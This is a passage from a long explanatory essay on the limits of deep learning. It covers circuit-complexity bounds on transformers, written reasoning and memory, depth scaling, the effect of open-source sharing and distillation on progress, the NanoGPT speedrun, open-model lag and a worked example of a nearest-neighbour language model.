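- The number of bits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of n.
- The model does not read its own output.

More precision would not help much. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) showed that the limit still holds if the number of bits grows as fast as any fixed power of n.

TC⁰ contains multiplication and division of numbers of any length, but it probably doesn't contain the problem of tracking what five cups hold as their contents are swapped. If cups 1 to 5 hold balls A, B, C, D and E, swapping the contents of cups 1 and 3 gives C B A D E. Swapping 3 and 5 then gives C B E D A, and swapping 4 and 2 gives C D E B A, so ball E is now in cup 3. If the first two swaps had come in the other order, E would be in cup 1. There are only 120 possible arrangements and each step is simple, but the task is hard for a transformer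 because the list of swaps can be any length while the number of layers is fixed.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* why five is the critical number. With five or more objects, the task is complete for a class called NC¹, whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. "Complete" means that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into a list of swaps, so a TC⁰ circuit for the swaps would make the two classes equal. With four or fewer objects, the possible rearrangements break down into simpler counting tasks, which TC⁰ circuits can do. Tracking a chess game is as hard as tracking the five balls if the record gives only each move's starting and finishing squares.

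All this matters only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which nobody has proved. Merrill and colleagues note that no problem solvable in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n) is even known to be outside TC⁰. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) still had to assume the separation. That month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of algebraic problems. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the result gives no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹.

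Most theorists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but conjectures like this can fail. The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had derived many other limits from it since 1999. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a faster algorithm in October 2026, which refuted the hypothesis.

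No transformer can compute the permanents of arbitrarily large square tables of numbers in a single pass, and this limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. A table's permanent is found by choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent lies outside the strictest version of TC⁰, and Chiang later showed that transformers lie inside that version. This is hardly a special weakness of transformers, though, because nobody knows a fast way for any computer to calculate permanents.

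Even if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a deep model could in principle handle long sequences of swaps before the limit mattered. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, instead of following the swaps one at a time. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. If a round took five layers, a 100-layer model could handle the million. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their theorem applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so it is unlikely to explain why a model fails on a few hundred swaps.

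The limit also comes from the transformer's design, and not all neural networks share it. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, so a longer input gets more steps. Merrill and colleagues trained several designs on a close relative of the five-ball task. One recurrent layer was enough at every length they tried, while transformers needed more layers as the lists grew. But traditional recurrent networks are hard to train in parallel, and parallel training made enormous models affordable. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. Newer designs partly avoid this tradeoff. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, can in theory track any system with finitely many states and still trains efficiently on modern chips.

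### What written steps and memory add

The TC⁰ theorem does not cover a transformer that reads its own output. Such a model can write down the new arrangement after each swap and then apply the next swap to that line, so the text serves the same purpose as a recurrent network's stored state. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, and each line needs only a few layers of computation.

How much this adds depends on how many steps the model can write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that a number of steps proportional to log n adds only a little. If the number is proportional to n, a transformer can track the balls. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, slightly modified transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

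Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers can compute anything that any computer can if there is no limit on the number of steps. They showed that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step the transformer outputs the symbol the head writes, the direction it moves and the machine's new state. It uses attention to look up what the head last wrote in a cell. The proof assumes perfect precision and text of unlimited length. Real models have neither, and Merrill and Sabharwal concluded that practical transformers are not universal in this sense. Strictly speaking, a laptop isn't universal either, because its memory is finite.

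A separate memory has the same effect, without requiring the model to keep everything in its text. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected a Google language model to a store that it could read from and write to, and left its weights unchanged. The combination exactly simulated a small universal Turing machine, one that can run any program given enough time and memory. This removes the theoretical ceiling for systems with a growing memory. But the machine has 15 states and two symbols, so the model only had to apply about thirty rules without mistakes. Very simple devices can be universal, so being universal is little evidence that a system could discover a proof or run a company. The result also doesn't address the practical question of whether stored experience helps with new problems.

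### Limits on every program

No program can solve certain problems, even with unlimited time and memory. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. We could then write a program D that takes any program's code, uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own code, and then does the opposite. If D receives its own code, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. So H cannot exist, whether it is built from a neural network or from handwritten rules. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematicians can do mathematics that no program can, but few experts agree, and no one has shown a general method for deciding which programs stop.

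Other problems are solvable but apparently take far too long. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Among three billion users, the number of groups of 300 has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Thousands of other problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

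The conjecture that no such method exists, P ≠ NP, was still unproved on 3 December 2026. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The theorist Scott Aaronson has become much more hopeful of one. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he gave the conjecture a 96% chance of being true, and a day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now felt a proof was not far off. If the conjecture is true, the limit applies to people as well as machines, and it is a limit on the worst cases. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with neural networks that do perfectly well on the instances we care about. None of this is a reason to think deep learning will stop short of human ability, although it does rule out literally unbounded progress.

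### Solutions that training does not find

A network may be able to represent an algorithm that gradient descent never reaches. In Marcus's experiment with even numbers, the examples left the answer open, but training can fail even when the examples settle it. Suppose each input has 40 binary digits, and the answer is whether a secret set of 20 of them contains an odd number of 1s. A small network can represent this rule. But a rule that uses only 19 of the 20 digits is right exactly half the time. Getting closer to the right set therefore doesn't lower the loss, and gradient descent has almost nothing to guide it among roughly 138 billion possible sets. An ordinary algebraic method finds the set from a few dozen examples.

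Intermediate steps help here too. If the training examples also show the running total after each relevant digit, the model only has to learn a series of easy steps. Written reasoning can therefore make a task learnable as well as computable, if someone supplies the steps or the model finds them by trial and error. Theory offers little guidance about when that will happen. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, most of the research has been about what transformers can express, not what they can learn.

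The clearest recent evidence of a gap between what a network can compute and what it learns comes from StateBench. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced this benchmark, which consists of lists of updates to variables at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, variables never change after they are first set. At the second level, updates replace the old value, at the third they add to it, and the hardest level includes swaps. According to the theory, an idealised transformer can handle everything except the swaps, however long the list. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on longer ones.

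The transformers did not generalise reliably even on the easiest level. Some versions failed as soon as the lists were longer than in training, and others lasted until about ten times that length. On the swaps, they did not fully learn lists of the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet models generalised perfectly on the three easier levels, up to 64,000 updates. They also learned the swaps at the training lengths, and one version stayed accurate up to about ten times that length. These were small networks trained for a single purpose, but the results show that a network's design affects what it learns in training as well as what it can compute in principle.

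Much larger models have a milder form of the problem. The researchers also tested four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both released in September 2026. All four did well when updates replaced old values, but when updates added to existing values or swapped them, accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

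Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had set off a public argument about failures like these in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared models with and without long written reasoning, including two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

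On the easiest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as those with it, or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, and on the hardest puzzles both kinds of model scored zero. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. Claude with reasoning almost always managed five disks, or 31 moves, but failed with ten, which take 1,023. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started to write less, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. They did no better when the researchers put the correct algorithm in the prompt.

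Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. His best objection was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of travellers can't all cross in a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for failing. He also argued that the models ran out of tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks require around 330,000, five times the limit. That is a good explanation for failures at 15 disks but not at ten, which need only about 10,000 tokens. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They could evidently produce the algorithm, but Apple was testing whether they could carry it out move by move. Lawsen later said that his reply had begun as a joke and contained errors.

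Small errors explain much of the collapse without any sudden loss of reasoning ability, because a single wrong move fails the puzzle. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 31 moves without a mistake in 73% of attempts, but completes 1,023 moves in only about one attempt in 29,000. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it would complete the longer puzzle 36% of the time. Small errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which is the more interesting of Apple's findings.

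Later experiments supported some of the criticism. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published that July, a Spanish team removed the impossible river puzzles, and models then solved versions with over 100 pairs. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could work in stages. In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave a small language model the strategy and had it make one move per call, with several calls voting on each move. The scaffold kept track of the disks, and the voting removed mistakes. The ceiling Apple found was therefore real for a single model working alone, but engineers got past it within months without training a better model. Their method requires someone to first divide the task into small steps that calls can vote on, which is easy for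 the Tower of Hanoi but hard for most research.

### More layers

Splitting work into written steps gives a model more sequential computation, as would adding layers. In September, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) proposed in *Computational depth is all you need* that developers pursue extra layers much more seriously. Leading models have had around 100 layers since GPT-3, although almost everything else about them has grown enormously. Vegesna and Dahal object that written reasoning wastes information. A model's final layer holds about 100,000 bits, but each token it writes carries only about 17. With more layers, the model could continue its calculation without repeatedly reducing it to words.

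Stacking more layers doesn't work well, because the later ones tend to do almost nothing. Vegesna and Dahal therefore distinguish the number of layers from computational depth, the number that affect the prediction. To estimate computational depth, they convert the state after each layer into a prediction and look for the point where it nearly matches the final one. To increase this depth, they add layers partway through training, after the network has learned the simpler patterns, and at intervals they rescale the signal and mix an earlier layer's output back in.

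They report that their networks need 1.6 times less compute than standard ones to reach the same loss in training runs of 10²⁰ operations, and they project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. The projection depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents, 0.1112 for the standard design and 0.1168 for theirs, extrapolated over a millionfold increase in compute. If the true difference were half as large, the gain at 10²⁶ would be about 2.2. They also found that language models kept improving up to 128 layers at a fixed width, but the deeper networks had more parameters, so the improvement may not be due to depth alone.

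The most striking evidence comes from simulated robots. Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* describes networks with up to 1,024 layers. When Vegesna and Dahal repeated part of this work, a simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself towards its goal, one with 16 layers walked upright, and one with 256 got over a wall. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face planting to parkour* adds that traditional reinforcement learning methods did not benefit from the extra depth, and that agents gained little from it when they learned from recorded data. Language models may not improve in the same way.

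The networks of 10⁷ layers that Vegesna and Dahal have in mind would still do a fixed number of rounds per token. In theory they would be subject to the same TC⁰ limit as a network of 100 layers, though they could do much more computation before it mattered. A network that reuses its layers can avoid the limit if it can use them more times on longer inputs. Geiping and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly. The model got better at mathematics and programming when it repeated the block more often, without writing any extra text.

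## Does open-source sharing raise the limit or only help others catch up?

Vegesna and Dahal could test very deep networks on a simulated humanoid because the Princeton team had already described how to train them. Much of the progress in deep learning happens this way. Someone publishes a method, and others reproduce it, modify it, combine it with other changes and publish the result.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in February 2024, has been through all these steps. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43,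 or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Earlier methods usually trained a second large network to estimate how well an attempt should have gone. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. In a side experiment, it applied similar training to a 32-billion-parameter model that its rival Alibaba had released, and the model reached 47% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Two months later *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance, reported 50% from the same starting model in half as many training steps. One of the team's changes was to drop problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because the model learns nothing when every reward equals the average. ByteDance then published its own code and the problems it had trained on.

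Leading laboratories can also use published methods, so sharing a method can improve the best models even if none of them is open. The clearest example is the transformer, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper and OpenAI used for its GPT models. Published models help the leaders less, because a laboratory gains little from downloading a model weaker than its own. Whether sharing raises the limit or only helps others catch up therefore depends largely on whether people share methods or models.

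### Papers, code, weights and data

A paper gives readers an idea and some evidence for it, but they have to write their own program and may miss details the paper leaves out. With the code, they can run the same procedure, change one part and see whether the gain came from that part. With the weights, they can run the finished model on their own machines, study it and train it further, but they can't repeat the pretraining with something changed. They also need the data for that, and having it would let them find out which examples produced which ability, or whether the test questions were in the training text.

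Developers share weights far more readily than data. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium did release the weights, data and training code of a national model, but this is unusual.

One reason is that a company can get many of the commercial benefits of openness by releasing only the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled its model Kimi K3. Releasing the weights allows other organisations to run the model on their own chips, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. They can do this without Moonshot explaining how it made the model.

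The missing data matter because a lot of progress comes from data. Interconnects' 2025 *State of play of AI progress* describes the work as messy and intuitive. In an open project called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning, which Interconnects calls a lucky find. Publishing such a data set saves others from having to rediscover it, while publishing only the weights gives them the improved model without showing what improved it.

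### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets followers learn even from a model whose owner has published nothing. A developer who has the weights of this "teacher" can train a "student" model to match its probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities are more informative than the original text. Where the text has the word "big", the teacher might assign "big" a 60% chance and "large" 40%. If the teacher is available only as a paid service, the developer can send it questions and train the student on the answers.

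Distillation takes little compute because the teacher model has already searched for the solutions. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its paper on R1. Reinforcement learning had brought Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model to 47% on the competition problems. When DeepSeek instead trained the model on worked solutions from R1, it reached 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, so the student closed most of the gap with its teacher but did not overtake it.

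A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy its mistakes, but a student can do better if something other than the teacher selects the examples. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in one of four attempts, and the developer checks the answers and trains the student only on the correct ones. The student may then solve such problems more often than the teacher. The improvement comes from the checking, as it does in reinforcement learning. Distillation can also help a leading laboratory indirectly, by turning its largest model into a cheaper one that can make many more attempts for the same money. Interconnects attributes much of the recent progress in the later stages of training to distillation from bigger, stronger models.

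But distillation may also slow progress at the frontier a little. If competitors can copy a new ability within weeks, the first developer has less incentive to pay for developing it. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one factor.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

It is usually hard to tell how much open work contributes, because published models differ in size, data and cost. The NanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem by holding most things fixed. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone can enter, and every record is published with its code.

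The target is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 3.8%. The target and the starting time of 45 minutes come from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the early rules, which require contestants to leave the stream of training text unchanged and run their program enough times to show that it didn't reach the target by luck.

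| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better learning rate; newer way of encoding word positions |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimiser |
| October 2024 | 15.2 min | Several small changes to the network's design |
| November 2024 | 5.0 min | A new software library for attention |
| January 2025 | 3.0 min | Many small changes |
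| March 2026 | 1.4 min | About 55 further records |
| October 2026 | 39.9 s | Low-precision arithmetic, fewer layers and a large table of word sequences |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from 37 billion tokens of text |

Muon is the best example of sharing in both directions. It changes how training adjusts the weights between two layers, which form a matrix. Gradient descent would change this matrix by G, which can be written as U × S × Vᵀ, where U and V give a set of directions and S gives the strength of the change in each. Usually the change is much stronger in a few directions than in the rest. Muon replaces G with U × Vᵀ, which makes the change about equally strong in every direction. Calculating U × Vᵀ exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. It needed about two-thirds as much text to reach the same loss and took less than 2% more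 time per step.

Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, had worked out parts of Muon in an earlier contest on image recognition. He got the fast approximation from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. After Muon set a record, Moonshot AI adapted it for much larger models and used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Another Chinese developer used Muon for GLM-4.5. Researchers elsewhere published improved versions of Muon, and speedrunners adopted two of them, each saving less than a second.

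Most of the speedrun's gains came from existing ideas, though. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented during the speedrun for only 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention (Muon), compared with a third of the later ones. So the contestants mostly caught up with published research before they began to add to it, and counting only new discoveries would miss most of the benefit of sharing.

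The pace was very uneven. The contestants made training 15 times as fast in the first eight months, then only about doubled its speed in the next fourteen. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025. Training then became almost 13 times as fast between March and the end of October 2026, although the times up to early 2026 could reasonably have suggested that the contest was approaching its limit.

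Much of that last jump came from looking up stored information about text. A record set in early 2026 had used a table of information about pairs of tokens. METR traces this idea to a 2017 technique and to a DeepSeek method called Engram. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) took it much further. It uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to record which token follows each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. After "If you prick us, do we not", for example, the table can supply "bleed". On rare passages like this one, a model without hints had a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, while Brunborg's had a loss between 0.03 and 0.19.

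This is a clever solution, but the table covers far more text than the model trains on, so the contest time no longer measures only how efficiently a network learns from its examples. The method would probably help a leading model less, because it has already trained on trillions of tokens and seen the famous quotations many times.

Many of the earlier gains carried over to larger models. In October 2024 contestants used their recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the usual size. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The recipe therefore cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, a smaller gain than the roughly 3.5-fold speedup it gave on the small model at the time. Jordan agrees that some tricks are unlikely to work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

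### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates for the whole field depend heavily on the model size they describe. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which fitted a formula to published results from 2012 to 2023. It found that training became about 2.8 times as efficient every year, so the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months.

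Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested the main innovations experimentally to find out where such gains came from. For small models, which took about 10¹⁸ operations to train, they could account for only a 155-fold gain over the same period, or 1.6 times a year. For the largest models, the gain was nearly 7,000-fold, mostly because transformers had replaced an older type of recurrent network. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, while most of the other innovations they tested helped about equally at every scale. If an advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a factor of 2 in a small experiment becomes 64 after five such increases.

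In a newer analysis, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach used the speedrun as an independent check. Training a model of GPT-2's size became about 1.6 times as efficient each year from 2019 to 2026, which he calls suspiciously close to the earlier figure for small models. The speedrun keeps the training text the same, and a rough allowance for better text and better use of it raises the estimate to 2.2. The analysis came out before Brunborg's record, which would raise the rate considerably if included.

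In Hoffmann's formula, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 100 times as much compute. Better algorithms would have the same effect in four and a half years if they improved efficiency 2.8 times a year, but would take nearly ten years at 1.6 times a year. None of these estimates measures how much of the progress came from open work, since published results include those of large companies.

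Gundlach's finding about scale is a problem for the optimistic view of sharing. If the most valuable ideas show their full worth only in enormous training runs, a volunteer with eight chips may discard one because it looks mediocre. Gundlach found no clear example of such an idea in the speedrun, although METR suggests that Muon may be one. But small experiments can at least find these ideas. The Google team trained its first transformers on eight chips in 2017, in a few days at most. Only later, much larger runs showed how good the design was, and OpenAI could do those runs because Google had published it.

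### How far behind are open models?

If sharing helps others catch up, open-weight models should stay close behind closed ones, and they do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares each open model with the first public closed model that scored at least as well on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

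A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. A single model can also change the lag sharply within weeks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest lag, nearly ten months, at DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. The two pages use different tests, but the main reason for the difference is probably that R1 could reason at length and V3 couldn't.

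The measured lag also depends heavily on the test. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This suggests that open models owe part of their scores to training for well-known tests. However, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model appeared in October, it scored above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on another index.

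In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these figures count from the day a closed model became public. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind their best work is probably longer.

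A short lag between open and closed models tells us little about whether deep learning has a ceiling. If closed models hit a ceiling tomorrow at a score of 368, open models would presumably catch up some months later, but only because closed models had stopped improving. If the lag stays at four months while closed models keep improving, open models are improving about as fast. In that case, the evidence against a ceiling comes from the closed models' scores.

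Open models may not overtake closed ones, even if they catch up quickly. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would take the lead in about eleven months. But copying is easier than discovering, so we expect developers of open models to slow down as they run out of things to copy. Interconnects expects closed models to keep unlocking more valuable tasks, leaving open ones in what it calls "perpetual catch-up".

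Moonshot reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1 within about two months, despite its shortage of chips. The level that a leading laboratory reaches at great expense therefore soon becomes cheaper to reach, so the method does not fix the high cost of the first model.

### If the best methods are secret

The leading laboratories publish much less than they used to. If their best methods stay private, open researchers may be building on weaker ones, and what one laboratory learns does not help the others.

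R1 is good evidence against the first worry. OpenAI had revealed little about how it trained o1, but R1 came 130 days after the first closed model with a comparable score. Knowing from o1 that long reasoning worked was apparently enough for other researchers to find a way to produce it. DeepSeek then published its version, so secrecy delayed the spread of the method by a few months.

The second worry is harder to answer. If gw is right that an unsolved scaling problem held back OpenAI's pretraining for two years, a paper from Anthropic, whose pretraining loss seems to have kept falling, might have saved OpenAI much of that time. Secrecy can slow the leaders as well as the followers, and the frontier of 2026 may be lower than it would have been with more sharing. Some advantages would remain even if everyone published their methods. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026)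 suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and a competitor without millions of users would lack that feedback even if it knew the methods.

Open work also depends on somebody paying for large training runs. Speedrun participants could discover Muon on eight chips, but showing that it works on a trillion-parameter model took Moonshot's budget. This makes open progress vulnerable to a few companies' decisions.

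### The long life of DeepSeek-V3's design

DeepSeek's influence on other models has led some people to worry that sharing has already used up the good ideas. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, combined two methods that DeepSeek had published earlier. The first, a form of "mixture of experts", divides much of the network into many small parts and uses only a few for each token, so V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. The second, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory that a model needs for long texts. A transformer normally stores a large set of numbers for every earlier token, but DeepSeek's version stores a compressed summary from which it can recover what it needs. In an earlier DeepSeek model, this and related changes cut the stored numbers by 93%.

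Other developers adopted DeepSeek-V3's whole design with few changes. Kimi K2 has nearly the same structure, with 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer instead of 256 and half as many attention heads. The French company Mistral used a close relative of the design for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. DeepSeek itself kept the design for R1 and, a year after V3, for V3.2, which added a more selective form of attention. Several capable teams were free to change anything and changed little, so perhaps there was not much left to gain from altering the design.

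This is reasonable evidence of diminishing returns from changes to the network's design. Similarly, in the speedrun, design changes dominated the early records and other kinds of improvement became more important later. But teams have another reason to keep a shared design. The software for training and running it already exists, so an alternative has to be good enough to justify rewriting that software. A better design could go unused for some time.

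Progress also continued while the design stayed the same. The models that share V3's structure differ greatly in ability because their developers changed the data, the optimiser and the reinforcement learning. Similarly, in Patel and Han's experiments, newer text improved efficiency about three times as much as newer designs did. Some developers have also changed the structure more radically. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, uses Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers. The long use of V3's design therefore looks like the flat part of one of Lovely's S-curves.

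### Export controls

Governments could interrupt this sharing. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, simplifies licensing for other open-source exports, and does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website or app. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that developers must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

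The exemption protects work that others have already built on, such as GRPO and the design of DeepSeek-V3. But developers might publish the next such method late or keep it to themselves. Much would depend on how easily officials grant the simplified licences. Without Kimi and the other Chinese models, open models would have lagged by 177 days instead of 93 at the start of December, on Raschka's measure. The leading closed models would have scored the same that day, although their developers would have had fewer new papers to read in the following months.

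## Can stored experience solve problems a system has not met before?

Publishing methods lets research groups use each other's solutions. A memory could similarly let a single system apply what it learned on one problem to the next. How much this helps depends on how different the next problem is. Looking up the answer to a repeated question saves work but adds no new ability.

### Where a system keeps what it has learned

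Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, finds out that a client wants invoices in euros. Its developer could train the preference into the model's parameters. The agent could leave the fact in its context, the text the model is working from, where it lasts until the session ends. Or the scaffold could save the fact in external memory, such as a file or a database, and copy it back into the context whenever an invoice comes up.

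Parameters hold an enormous amount of information that a model can use without a lookup, but changing them takes training, and single facts are hard to inspect or delete. Information in the context takes effect immediately, but space is limited. External memory can grow as long as storage is added, but it helps only if the scaffold finds the right entry. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses θ for the parameters and s for everything a system keeps outside them. In this notation, learning is any step that uses experience to improve the pair (θ, s). Most research on agent memory keeps θ fixed and changes only s.

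External memory for networks is older than large language models. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), DeepMind researchers connected a network to a table of numbers that it could read from and write to. The network read a weighted average of all the rows rather than a single row, so a small change in the weights made a small change in the result, and gradient descent could train the whole system. The network learned from examples alone to copy, sort and recall lists. After training on lists of up to 20 items, it could copy much longer ones with few mistakes, which an ordinary recurrent network of the time could not.

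Memory networks, which Facebook researchers introduced the same year, stored whole sentences and learned to choose the ones that answered a question, such as where Joe had left the milk. Retrieval-augmented generation, from 2020, added passages from Wikipedia to a language model's input before it answered. In 2022 DeepMind's RETRO, which retrieved passages from a database of two trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as GPT-3 while using one twenty-fifth as many parameters.

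### How a memory changes a prediction

The nearest-neighbour language model shows what a memory contributes more clearly than most systems, because it adds one to a finished model without any further training. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, described how it works:

1. Run the trained model over a body of text. At each position, save a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text so far, together with the word that came next.
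2. To predict a word in a new text, compute the same kind of list and find the saved lists closest to it.
3. Give each of these neighbours a weight of e^(−d), where d is its squared distance. Add up the weights for each next word and divide by the total. This gives p_memory.
4. Mix the result with the model's own prediction: p = w·p_memory + (1 − w)·p_model.

Suppose the text is "The lighthouse was built in", and the model alone gives "1874" a 2% chance. The memory returns three neighbours (the real system used 1,024). Two, with d = 1, continued with "1874", and the third, with d = 2, continued with "1902". Their weights are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135, so p_memory for "1874" is 0.736/0.871, or 84%. With w = 0.25, which worked best on Wikipedia text, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.02, or about 23%. The loss on that word drops from 3.9 to 1.5.

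If the memory finds nothing useful, the final probability is still three-quarters of the model's, so the loss on a word can rise by at most 0.29. The loss can fall by much more than that when the word depends on a rare fact.

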